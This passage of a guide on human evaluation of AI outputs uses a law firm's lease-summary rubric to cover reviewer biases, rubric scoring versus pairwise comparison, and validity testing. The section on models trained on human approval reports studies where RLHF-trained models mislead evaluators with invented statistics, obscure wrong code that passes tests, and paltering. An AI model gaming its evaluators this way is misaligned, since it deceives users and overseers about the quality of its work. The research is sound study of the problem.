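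*Halo* occurs when a reviewer's overall impression affects their verdicts on separate criteria. A solicitor who finds a summary clumsy may mark C2 (break clause and notice period) as not met, even though the summary gets both right. Yang and colleagues list halo among the known weaknesses of rubric scoring. If all five verdicts reflect one impression, the firm learns little about what the assistant needs to improve.

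Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, found a halo effect by showing crowd workers some outputs that an AI model had written for a different request. The mismatch made these outputs irrelevant but no less accurate, and workers had instructions to judge the facts regardless of the request. They still reported more factual errors and more self-contradictions in the mismatched outputs.

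The usual remedy for the halo effect is to judge one criterion at a time. According to *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of how researchers evaluate machine-written text, collecting judgements in separate tasks makes scores on different criteria less correlated but costs more. Sunkavalli found that asking an AI grader about each quality separately halved its halo effect. Neither result proves that the scores became more accurate, because a summary that is good in one respect is often good in others, so accurate scores would also be correlated.

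If a solicitor spends 20 of the 30 minutes per summary reading the lease, judging the five criteria on five separate days would take 5 × 20 + 10 = 110 minutes instead of 30, because the solicitor would have to reread the lease each day. A quicker option is to leave C4 (fit to send to a client unedited) until last, so that solicitors check the facts before they commit to an overall opinion. This may not help much, because Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form such opinions on first reading without realising it.

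### Crowding in the middle of the scale

Some reviewers avoid extreme marks. If the solicitors marked summaries out of 10, such a reviewer might give 7 to an excellent summary and 4 to a dreadful one. The order would still be right, but a pass mark of 8 would fail both. Averaging doesn't help if the whole panel marks this way.

The scores in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) show how hard this is to diagnose. People had rated machine-written news summaries from 1 to 5:

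| Quality | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 5% | 14% | 36% | 20% | 25% |
| Relevance | 2% | 5% | 27% | 44% | 22% |
| Fluency | 0% | 2% | 8% | 2% | 88% |
| Consistency | 2% | 7% | 2% | 0% | 89% |

The most common mark for coherence was 3, but nearly all the marks for fluency and consistency were 5. The reviewers may have avoided high and low marks for coherence, or the summaries may have been middling on coherence and excellent on the other two. To tell which, the firm would need summaries of known quality, such as one written by a senior partner and one that a trainee has deliberately ruined. Verdicts of "met" or "not met" avoid the problem because they have no middle option.

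### Order and fatigue

A reviewer's opinion of one output can depend on the outputs they saw before it. In a *contrast effect*, an average summary looks worse after three excellent ones. *The sights and insights of examiners in objective structured clinical examinations*, an article on practical exams for medical students, reports that examiners who have just seen good performances give borderline candidates lower marks than examiners who have just seen poor ones. The effect appears in many kinds of exam, and examiners don't realise it affects them.

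Good work can also have the opposite effect, called *assimilation*, and raise the mark of whatever follows it. *Sequential Effects in Essay Ratings* found evidence of this among essay markers. The firm therefore can't simply add a point to every summary that follows a good one. Position may also matter. *Sequential effects in Olympic synchronized diving scores* cites research in which contestants who performed first or last received better evaluations.

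Effects like these may help explain why identical content received ratings from one end of the scale to the other in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), an analysis of people's ratings of AI responses. The paper suggests that people also used the scale differently, and that some had no real opinion about routine responses such as greetings. It proposes using random order and repeat ratings to detect these problems.

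*Fatigue* makes reviewers less careful as a session goes on, and *drift* is a gradual change in their standards. Suppose each solicitor catches 70% of invented lease terms in the first ten summaries, 60% in the next ten and 50% in the last ten. If all three solicitors read in the same order, they all miss 0.3³ = 2.7% of the invented terms in the first ten summaries and 0.5³ = 12.5% of those in the last ten. If each reads in a different random order, they all miss about 6.4% of the invented terms in every summary.

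Random order is already common practice. Li and colleagues, for example, shuffled the items for every session and left about a week or more between sessions so that the students would forget the scores they had given. They didn't measure how much either step helped. Statistical correction is harder because, as *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) points out, the usual models assume that a reviewer's severity doesn't depend on the order in which the work is scored.

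The firm could measure these effects with the design in *Determining influence, interaction and causality of contrast and sequence effects*, in which 38 medical examiners scored the same videos in different orders. Some saw a given video early and others late, and some saw it after weaker students and others after stronger ones. The firm could put the same summary, with a planted error, near the start of one solicitor's batch and near the end of another's. If the solicitors catch more errors near the start, shorter sessions should help.

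### Confident and polished writing

Randomizing the order of outputs and adding reviewers do little to correct for a preference that most people share. Suppose two assistants invent the same right to renew a lease. One writes "The tenant may renew for five years" and the other writes "The lease appears to allow renewal". C5 (states a term that is not in the lease) applies equally to both, but a solicitor is more likely to check the second sentence.

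Hosking and colleagues tested the effect of confidence by giving AI models hidden instructions to sound either authoritative or unsure. Crowd workers marked errors in the outputs, and the researchers carefully checked a sample themselves. The workers missed more factual errors in the authoritative outputs and fewer in the hesitant ones. They also reported more factual errors in hesitant outputs than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer in the hesitant ones. Assertiveness correlated with overall quality scores (0.68), but this doesn't show that sounding assertive raised the scores, because better answers may also sound more confident.

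Reviewers may favor answers with citations even when the citations don't support the claims. In *Search Arena* (2025), members of the public cast more than 12,000 votes between pairs of AI answers based on web searches. They preferred longer answers and answers with more citations. An AI model then checked about 800 conversations to see whether each cited page supported the claim attached to it. Votes were correlated almost as strongly with irrelevant citations as with supporting ones (Bradley–Terry coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29). Because these are correlations, something else about the answers may explain the votes.

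Researchers seem harder to impress. *SciArena* (2025) collected their votes on AI answers to scientific questions, and they preferred citations that were relevant and attached to the right claim. The coefficient for length was 0.141, compared with 0.33 in *Search Arena*. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, reanalysed 12,249 of these votes by 102 researchers. For each increase of one standard deviation in the difference between two answers, they estimated the change in the chance of winning:

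| Difference between the answers | Change in the chance of winning, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| More content that the other answer lacks | +4.2 |
| Greater variety of sources | +1.8 |
| Greater length | −1.2 (not significant) |
| More citations | −3.5 |

Length had no clear effect once the analysis accounted for content and citations. The researchers may have preferred longer answers mainly because those answers contained more content. They could also open the cited sources to check the answers, unlike a reader who sees only a summary.

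Polish may matter most when people give an overall verdict. In *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (2026), people compared a human's notes on ableist language with an AI model's. Sentence by sentence, they agreed with the two about equally often. But when they chose between the full sets, 43.9% preferred the AI's, 23.4% preferred the human's, and the rest had no preference. The researchers think the AI's notes may have seemed more coherent or better formatted. In *Substance over Style* (2025), however, users' overall rankings of AI coaches followed the coaches' substance more closely than their style.

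Hiding who wrote a text, known as blinding, removes one source of bias. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), readers judged literary texts more favourably when a label said that a human had written them, even when the label was false. The label had less effect on judgements of clarity and coherence. This is a further reason for the law firm to hide who wrote each summary, particularly if it includes some by solicitors. A confident tone can still influence blinded reviewers because it is part of the text.

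Another option is to tell reviewers what to ignore. The guidelines in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a collection of human preferences between AI responses, generally allow reviewers to use length only to break ties. It is unclear whether reviewers can follow such a rule. The firm could do more by putting every summary into the same template before review, although this would also hide real differences in layout.

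### Errors that take work to find

Reviewers tend to penalise obvious faults more than faults that take work to find. A solicitor, for example, can spot a missing heading at a glance, but may need to read several clauses to discover that a notice period is wrong. Hosking and colleagues found that refusals to answer, which are easy to see, reduced overall quality scores the most, while factual errors and misrepresentations of the request had much less effect. Expertise doesn't entirely solve the problem because, according to *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)* (2025), experts often have to work through a long solution themselves before they can spot a mistake in it.

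More time should help, but reviewers may not use it to check the right things. An alternative is to require evidence for each verdict, such as the number of the clause that supports it. This at least shows whether two solicitors who agree have found the same thing. In *Beyond Agreement* (Cotoranu, 2026), two cybersecurity experts rated 71 short explanations and justified their ratings. Their justifications varied even when their ratings matched. The study didn't test whether requiring justifications made the ratings more accurate.

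AI assistance can bias reviewers towards the model's answers. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, 410 crowd workers labelled texts, some of them with suggestions from an AI model. The suggestions didn't make the workers faster, but the workers felt more confident and their labels moved towards the model's. Evaluating the model against these assisted labels raised its F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) by as much as 0.56 on some labels. If the firm shows solicitors an autograder's verdicts and then tests the autograder against the solicitors' own verdicts, it could overestimate the autograder's accuracy in the same way.

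It would be safer for solicitors to record their own verdicts before looking at specific errors an AI model has reported. Such reports helped the medical adjudicators in Cecil and Freedman's study find errors that the first reviewers had missed, although the adjudicators may have agreed with some reports out of deference.

### Models trained on human approval

Reviewers' systematic errors matter more when a developer uses their ratings to train an AI model. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, a second model called a *reward model* learns to predict those ratings, and training pushes the first model towards outputs that the reward model scores highly. If reviewers rate wrong answers highly because they sound convincing, the model may learn to write convincingly even when it is wrong.

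Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether models trained with human feedback learn to mislead real evaluators. One model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and another wrote programs. The researchers trained the question-answering model in two ways, with a reward model specific to the task and with one based on general human preferences. They trained the programming model to pass the two easiest tests for each problem, because a pilot study had shown that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests.

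They hired 35 people through Upwork to judge the answers in three minutes each, and ten students with programming experience to judge the programs in ten minutes each. The evaluators earned more for correct judgements and didn't know whether an output came from before or after training. After training, they approved more outputs, but the outputs were hardly more often correct. The share of wrong outputs they approved rose sharply:

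| Task | Wrong outputs approved before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

With the task-specific reward, evaluators misjudged 58.5% of all answers after training, which is worse than random guessing. They put in at least as much effort as before. Those judging answers used the full three minutes both before and after training, and those judging programs spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests afterwards.

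The trained models had become better at defending wrong answers, for example with invented statistics and quotations. Their wrong programs were harder to read and sometimes passed every test an evaluator wrote. When Wen and colleagues instead trained models on whether the output was really correct, the models' mistakes misled people much less often.

The time limit probably explains some of this. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or nearly 4,000 English words. To finish one in three minutes, an evaluator would have to read more than 1,200 words a minute, several times the normal speed. Wen and colleagues didn't try other limits, so it is unclear how much extra time would have helped.

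*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, also disputes the training. It reports that the reward models for the question task never saw the passage. The model in training saw only the beginning, which in 86% to 88% of cases didn't contain enough information to answer the question. In those cases, the model could learn little except how to make its answers sound right.

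Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward, but supplied the full passages, used a newer model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original study it had stayed around 50%. They conclude that the missing text was entirely responsible for the original pattern, in which the reward rose while accuracy did not. That conclusion is too strong, because when they kept the newer model and removed the text again, accuracy stayed near chance but the model no longer gained reward while becoming less accurate. The change of model or the added reasoning must therefore have played some part.

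*Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, a version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong, includes a reply from Wen's team. The team said that many companies can't afford to train on long texts, and that it had withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, to imitate people who have no time to read it. Both points are reasonable, but the original paper didn't explain this choice, and readers took the training to be typical.

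The critics didn't repeat the human study or retrain the programming model. They found that the training had also cut off about a third of the programming problems, but said they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect on programming. So the experiment is good evidence that persuasive outputs can mislead people in a hurry, but weaker evidence that ordinary training produces such outputs.

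Other work also suggests that training a model on people's approval can make it more misleading. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), more than 80% of a model's responses got the top rating after this training, a higher share than before. In tests involving product recommendations, the model also produced more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and *paltering* (using true statements to mislead). Chandna and colleagues themselves accept that training on users' approval gives models an incentive to mislead, and that this has already happened in real products.

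*RLHS* (2025) tested the remedy of collecting ratings after people have seen the consequences of the advice. In a study of shopping advice, satisfaction with a model trained on immediate ratings fell sharply once people learned how their purchases had turned out. On other kinds of task, a model trained on ratings given in hindsight did better on every measure. The law firm can't wait years to see whether a landlord enforces a repair clause, but it could ask a solicitor to advise an imaginary client using only the summary, then compare that advice with the lease before marking the summary.

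The firm could also create this problem without training a model. If it tries fifty sets of instructions for the assistant and keeps the highest-scoring set, it may choose the one that best hides errors from its solicitors. It should therefore check that set on new leases and allow more time to review each one.

### When the output is better than the reference answer

Reviewers can also be wrong because the assistant is better at the subject than they are, or because the customer gave them a wrong answer to mark against. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished theoretical physics problems from leading researchers, with answers that a program can check. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at first seemed to have got several of them wrong, but checking with the experts who had written those problems revealed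 subtle errors in their own solutions. Astra's answer was right in every such case, which brought its score to 49 out of 50.

This isn't confined to one test. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists check the questions and reference answers in six existing tests. These are the results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol on two of them:

| Test | Questions before | Questions after | Score before | Score after |
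|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 202 | 116 | 47.3% | 78.7% |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50 | 49 | 61.0% | 87.2% |

The increase on HLE-Physics from 47.3% to 78.7% comes entirely from dropping questions, since the model got about 96 of the original 202 right and about 91 of the remaining 116. The physicists had checked only questions on which the model failed every attempt, so any flawed questions that it seemed to get right stayed in. CMT-Benchmark is better evidence because the physicists kept all but one of its questions and repaired 29 of them. The model's right answers rose from about 31 to about 43. However, some of the repairs clarified ambiguous questions, so errors in the reference answers didn't cause every earlier failure.

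The law firm could make the same mistake with C1. Suppose its rubric gives the rent as £84,000, but a later amendment raised it to £86,500. If the assistant read the amendment, all three solicitors would agree in marking its correct figure wrong. C5 has a similar risk, because a solicitor who missed a term may think the assistant invented it.

Such cases are easier to settle if the assistant has to give a clause number, since a solicitor can then check a clause they would not have found alone. When a normally reliable assistant contradicts the rubric, the firm should reread the lease before taking points away. It should also recheck a random sample of the answers it marked correct, because correcting only the apparent failures can only raise the score.

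## Whether rubric scores track quality

Rechecking the reference answers makes individual verdicts more accurate, but a score based on accurate verdicts can still be a poor measure of quality. If the firm's rubric required only five headings, such as "Rent" and "Repairs", the solicitors would agree on every verdict, and a summary with a false statement under each heading would score 5 out of 5.

No firm would choose such a crude rubric, but most rubrics fail in ways that are harder to see, and many customers never check. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 tests of language models from leading conferences and found that only 53.4% presented any evidence that they measured the ability in question. The review used a loose standard of evidence, which included, for example, authors' suggestions that their design captured what users want.

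### Testing validity without an answer key

One test is to compare rubric scores with an outcome that depends on the quality of the work but not on the reviewers. *APeB* (2026), a test of how well AI agents adapt to individual users, compared an autograder's rubric scores with how often the agents succeeded at their tasks. Models that succeeded more often also got higher rubric scores. But a customer who can measure success directly hardly needs a rubric to judge the overall result. *APeB* used its rubric mainly to find out which step had gone wrong.

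Outcomes are a poor measure of a legal document's quality. A dispute over a lease, for example, may take years to arise. Yang and colleagues also argue that outcomes are a poor guide in court cases.

Another test uses outputs that the customer has built to differ in quality. Nagl proposes altering a real answer in known ways and deciding beforehand how each change may affect the score. The proposal is for AI graders, but the firm could try it on its solicitors. Leaving aside C4 (fit to send to a client unedited), the lease rubric would give these results:

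| Change to a good summary | Correct effect on the score | Effect under the lease rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Pad it with general remarks about leases | No gain | No gain |
| Reword it without changing the meaning | None | None |
| Delete the warning about repairs | Lower | 3 points lower |
| Add an invented right to renew | Lower | 6 points lower, if the solicitors notice |
| Delete the ban on subletting | Lower | None |

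The last row shows the rubric's gap on subletting. Because the customer decides what counts as better, the test covers only faults the customer has thought of. The altered outputs may also differ in ways the customer didn't intend, such as length.

The firm could also check whether the scores predict what users later accept or correct. It would record every change solicitors make before a summary goes to a client, and see whether summaries with low scores needed more changes. However, people correct only the errors they notice, so a summary containing an invented right to renew would count as a success if everyone overlooked it. They also change wording they simply dislike. And if the firm uses only summaries that passed, it never learns whether the rejected ones were any worse. Solicitors would need to edit some of those too, without being told the scores.

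### Rubrics and comparisons in JudgmentBench

Yang and colleagues, from Stanford University, Snorkel AI and Harvey, tested rubric scoring against pairwise comparison on outputs deliberately written to differ in quality. For each of 30 legal tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote outputs at three levels, "excellent", "good" and "intermediate". The researchers set the level by telling the model how much analytical depth, precision, completeness, clarity, judgement and nuance to show. A lawyer with more than 30 years' experience judged the differences realistic for the work of junior lawyers.

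The researchers kept the differences small so that the comparisons would not be trivial. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 preferred the excellent output to the good one in only 69 of 100 pairs. The model wrote 50 versions at each level, and each lawyer saw one version per level for each task. The 51 lawyers gave 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons:

| | Pairwise comparison | Rubric scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Average rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
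| Single judgements in the intended direction | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per judgement | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

For rubric scoring, a "single judgement" here means checking which of two outputs the same lawyer scored higher, with a tie counting as half.

The gap in the first row looks much larger than the one in the second, although both come from the same judgements. The percentages describe one lawyer at a time. For the rank correlation, the researchers first pooled the judgements of about 17 lawyers on each task, which cancels out many individual errors, as in Condorcet's jury theorem. If 17 lawyers judge independently and each chooses the better output 66.9% of the time, their majority is right about 93% of the time, compared with only about 64% if each is right 54.2% of the time. The actual results were similar: depending on the two levels, pooled comparisons put them in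 the right order on 83% to 97% of tasks, and pooled rubric scores did so on 53% to 60%.

The rank correlation then exaggerates the difference because there are only three levels to rank. A task scores 1 for the intended order, 0.5 if two neighbouring levels swap, and −1 if the order is reversed. Random orderings would average 0, so 0.150 is very poor.

Pooling more rubric scores would not necessarily give a better measure of quality, because lawyers who correctly apply a rubric that gives no points for nuance will all ignore nuance.

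Which figure is more useful depends on the decision. A developer who can collect many judgements may care most about the rank correlation. A law firm that asks one solicitor to choose between two summaries should look at the 66.9%, which means the solicitor will choose wrongly about one time in three.

### What the comparisons rewarded

The rubrics often did not distinguish between the levels. When Yang and colleagues compared excellent and intermediate outputs one criterion at a time, 75.4% of the comparisons were ties. The excellent output got more points in 14.1% and fewer in 10.5%. In a sample of five rubrics, most criteria concerned one of the six qualities, but mainly completeness. An adequate memo and a brilliant one can both get the point for naming the filing deadline, for example.

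The comparisons had a different weakness, because the higher-quality output was also the longer one in 99.3% of them. A lawyer who always chose the longer document would have picked the better one almost every time without judging quality at all.

To examine this, the researchers asked 12 of the lawyers to judge 300 pairs again. They kept the excellent output but replaced the weaker one with a new version that was longer than the excellent one. The share of choices in favour of the excellent output fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. The researchers then assumed that length had helped the excellent output by L percentage points in the original pairs and hurt it by the same amount in the new ones, while all other differences, Q, stayed the same:

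70.3 = 50 + Q + L

43.7 = 50 + Q − L

This gives L = 13.3 and Q = 7.0, so about 66% of the original 20.3-point advantage over chance was associated with length.

With length balanced, the lawyers would have chosen the excellent output 57.0% of the time, not far above the 54.2% for rubric scoring. The comparison is rough because the 57.0% comes from a subset of the pairs and length may have affected the rubric scores too. The estimate is also uncertain, since the share of the advantage unrelated to length could be anywhere from about 6% to 57%. A preference for length is not necessarily a bias, because the longer outputs may have contained more useful analysis, and rewriting the weaker outputs at greater length may have improved them.

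However, the lawyers probably skimmed many of the documents. In half of the pairs, one output was at least 595 words longer than the other. A good reader needs about two minutes to read 595 words, which is more than the median time for a whole comparison. Each output appeared in two of a task's three pairs, so the lawyers didn't have to read every document afresh. But Yang and colleagues also suspect that they saved time with shortcuts such as favouring the longer document.

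More experienced lawyers didn't choose the intended output more often either. Lawyers with 4 to 7 years' experience chose it in 74.3% of comparisons, while those with at least 20 years did so in 55.7%. The more senior group had only seven lawyers, and they may have been careless. They may also have been less impressed by length, or the instructions for "excellent" work may not have matched what senior lawyers value.

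Nagl accepts that the study strongly challenges the use of rubrics for ranking answers, but objects to its design. The instructions raised or lowered all six qualities together, whereas real answers often cover some issues well and miss others, a difference that a rubric can catch. Also, although legal experts had written and reviewed the rubrics, nobody had validated them against graded answers.

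The researchers partly answered the objection about the levels with another set of outputs, which were strong in some qualities and weaker in others. GPT-5.4 again did better with comparisons (58% of judgements in the intended direction) than with rubrics (45%), but no lawyers judged these outputs. The objection to the rubrics still stands, because better rubrics might have narrowed the gap. The study therefore shows that experts can write rubrics that miss real differences, but not that rubrics in general do so. Nagl also develops AI graders that use rubrics, and acknowledges that this may bias the survey in their favour.

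### From comparisons to a scale

Like many researchers who collect comparisons, Yang and colleagues turned the lawyers' choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that X beats Y depends on the difference between their strengths, θ(X) and θ(Y). For a single pair, the strengths that best fit the choices satisfy

θ(X) − θ(Y) = ln(wins for X / wins for Y)

Suppose the law firm's solicitors compare two assistants' summaries of 18 leases and prefer Assistant X's on 12 of them. X is then ln(12/6) = 0.69 units stronger than Assistant Y. If Y also beats Assistant Z on 12 of 18 leases, X is 2 × ln(12/6) = 1.39 units stronger than Z. The model predicts that X would beat Z 80% of the time, even though nobody has compared them.

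If the solicitors do compare X with Z and X wins only half the time, no set of strengths fits all three results exactly, so the analyst uses the set that comes closest. A poor fit may be due to chance, or the solicitors may be judging different things in different pairs, perhaps accuracy in one and layout in another.

*Parameter estimation in Comparative Judgement* (2024) explains that once analysts know which pairs the reviewers compared, they can use the model to estimate strengths from each competitor's number of wins alone, regardless of which opponents it beat. A competitor that wins every comparison would have infinite estimated strength, so many analysts use a version of the model that pulls extreme estimates towards the middle.

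Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025), in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, analysed 101 sets of comparisons from several fields and found that ten comparisons per item are generally enough. They also recommend raising the usual threshold for the most common reliability estimate from 0.7 to 0.8.

### Evidence from schools

Each pupil sits several papers, so exam boards can check scores against an outside outcome, which most customers lack. If the scores on one essay reflect real ability, they should predict the same pupil's results on other papers. Benton and Gallacher applied this test to 150 English essays by pupils in England in *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?* Seventeen examiners had marked every essay, and other examiners had compared the essays in pairs.

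Scores from the comparisons predicted the pupils' other English results better than one examiner's marks did. The researchers then made artificial comparisons from the marks by noting which of two essays each examiner had marked higher. With the same number of judgements per essay and the same statistical model, these predicted the other results about as well as the real comparisons did. Comparison therefore did better because each essay received about 13 judgements and because an examiner's severity doesn't matter when they only choose between two essays, not because the essays were placed side by side.

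Comparison does make it quicker to collect so many judgements. One comparison of two essays took 3.5 minutes, while marking a single essay took an estimated 7 minutes. According to Schools Week's *New method of exams marking could transform teachers workload*, the exam regulator Ofqual also found comparison as reliable as traditional marking and much quicker than having two examiners mark each script.

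Benton and Gallacher conclude from the English essays that the standard reliability estimate is far too high when the results of earlier comparisons determine the pairs. For one group of examiners, a computer used those results to choose each new pair, and for another it chose pairs at random. The estimate was 0.97 for the first method and 0.72 for the second, but the scores from random pairs predicted the pupils' other results better.

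Single comparisons did worse than marks in a larger study. Gill (2022), in *The concurrent validity of Comparative Judgement outcomes compared with marks*, reanalysed 20 sets of comparisons of exam scripts. For each pair of scripts, he checked whether the examiners' choice or the original marks better matched the two pupils' results on other papers. The marks did better in 16 of the 20 sets. On one sociology paper, the correlation with the other results was 0.39 for marks and 0.22 for comparisons. Gill suggests that examiners may make poorer decisions when they judge scripts quickly and as a whole, or that comparisons may reward different skills.

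This seems to contradict the study of lawyers, but neither study used a neutral measure of quality. Gill's test used results on other papers, which were also marks, so it favours whatever mark schemes usually reward. The three levels in the legal study differed in length, which favours comparisons if lawyers like longer documents. The exam boards also had experienced examiners and established mark schemes, while many of the lawyers were probably using their rubrics for the first time.

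Kelly, Richardson and Isaacs (2022), in *Critiquing the rationales for using comparative judgement*, question some supporters' claim that comparison is valid by definition because it collects the views of experts. They object, among other things, that it is unclear who counts as an expert and that researchers often remove judges who disagree with the rest. Jones and Inglis (2023), in *The validity of comparative judgement*, agree that the method needs evidence of its validity and summarise their own.

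In their studies of mathematics, secondary pupils' numeracy predicted their comparison scores, but their writing ability did not. Among primary pupils, writing ability also predicted scores, so the judges were partly rewarding good explanations. Judges who had not studied mathematics since age 16 gave unreliable results. A law firm that switched to comparisons would therefore still need reviewers who understand leases.

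### The case for each method

A rubric's main advantage is that it shows what is wrong, and anyone who disagrees with a verdict can check it against the summary. Nagl values this highly because German law entitles exam candidates to the essential reasons for their grade. A comparison gives no reasons, and a candidate's rank can change when others join. *Judges views on pairwise comparative judgement and rank ordering* (2022) also lists comparative judgement's lack of diagnostic detail as a main disadvantage for teachers.

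A grader using a rubric can still miss a disastrous error. Nagl describes a Polish study in which AI models wrote three judgments for a professional exam. The exam committee failed all three for fundamental errors, giving them 8 to 37 points out of 100. An AI grader given the committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis gave them 85 to 90. An experienced lawyer might have rejected them after reading the crucial paragraph.

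Comparing two outputs can capture qualities that no criterion describes. Suppose two summaries score 14 out of 14, but one mentions the uncapped repair liability in its first sentence and the other in its last. A solicitor who compares them can prefer the first without a criterion for the order of topics. But if both summaries invent a right to renew, the solicitor must still choose one, and may choose the more fluent one. OpenAI's *GDPval* partly avoided this problem by comparing AI work with a professional's, which gave its results a fixed point of reference.

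Comparing outputs can also reduce the effect of a reviewer's personal taste. When Anand had autograders compare pairs instead of scoring each output, the highest reliability a single autograder could reach rose to 0.986. However, an AI system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its output came first. The firm should therefore vary the order, and could show some pairs in both orders to see whether its solicitors also favour the first output.

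### Combining the two

The simplest way to combine a rubric with direct comparison is to give the rubric to whoever is comparing two outputs. *ResearchQA* (2025), a test of AI answers to scholarly questions, had experts rate how fully each answer covered each rubric item and choose between answers. AI graders predicted the experts' choices better when they combined the rubric with a direct comparison than when they only compared. Rubric scores alone could be misleading, as one AI grader judged items completely covered 26.0% of the time, compared with 12.3% for the experts.

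Comparing answers with each other does not always work better than scoring them. In a study of US law-school exams that Nagl describes, an AI grader that used the professor's rubric to compare answers did no better than one that used it to score them. An exam rubric may already list most of what the professor cares about, leaving little for a comparison to add.

Comparisons can also help to write the rubric. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) trained an AI model while another model compared pairs of responses and turned their differences into new criteria. The trained model scored higher than one trained with a fixed, human-written rubric, even though the final test contained none of the new criteria. That test was itself a rubric, so the result doesn't show that people would prefer the responses.

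In *Multiple marking methods as alternatives to single marker analytical essay marking*, Walland and Benton (2026) developed a compromise for school essays called "levels-only" marking. The examiner chooses a described level for each quality, but not an exact mark within that level. This should save enough time for several examiners to mark each essay, as in comparative judgement, while still recording what each examiner thought of each quality.

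The law firm could use its rubric to reject summaries with invented terms or missing warnings, then have solicitors compare the rest. To get a pass mark as well as a ranking, it could add to the comparisons a summary of each lease that its partners consider barely acceptable. An assistant whose summaries beat these 73% of the time would be one unit above the pass mark on the Bradley–Terry scale. Nagl notes that nobody has yet tested comparisons that combine such fixed reference points with a reason for each criterion.

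The firm could also look for pairs in which solicitors prefer the summary with the lower rubric score, and ask them why. The solicitors may have missed an invented term, or they may like longer summaries. But if they say they preferred it because only it mentioned the ban on subletting, the firm can add that as a criterion.
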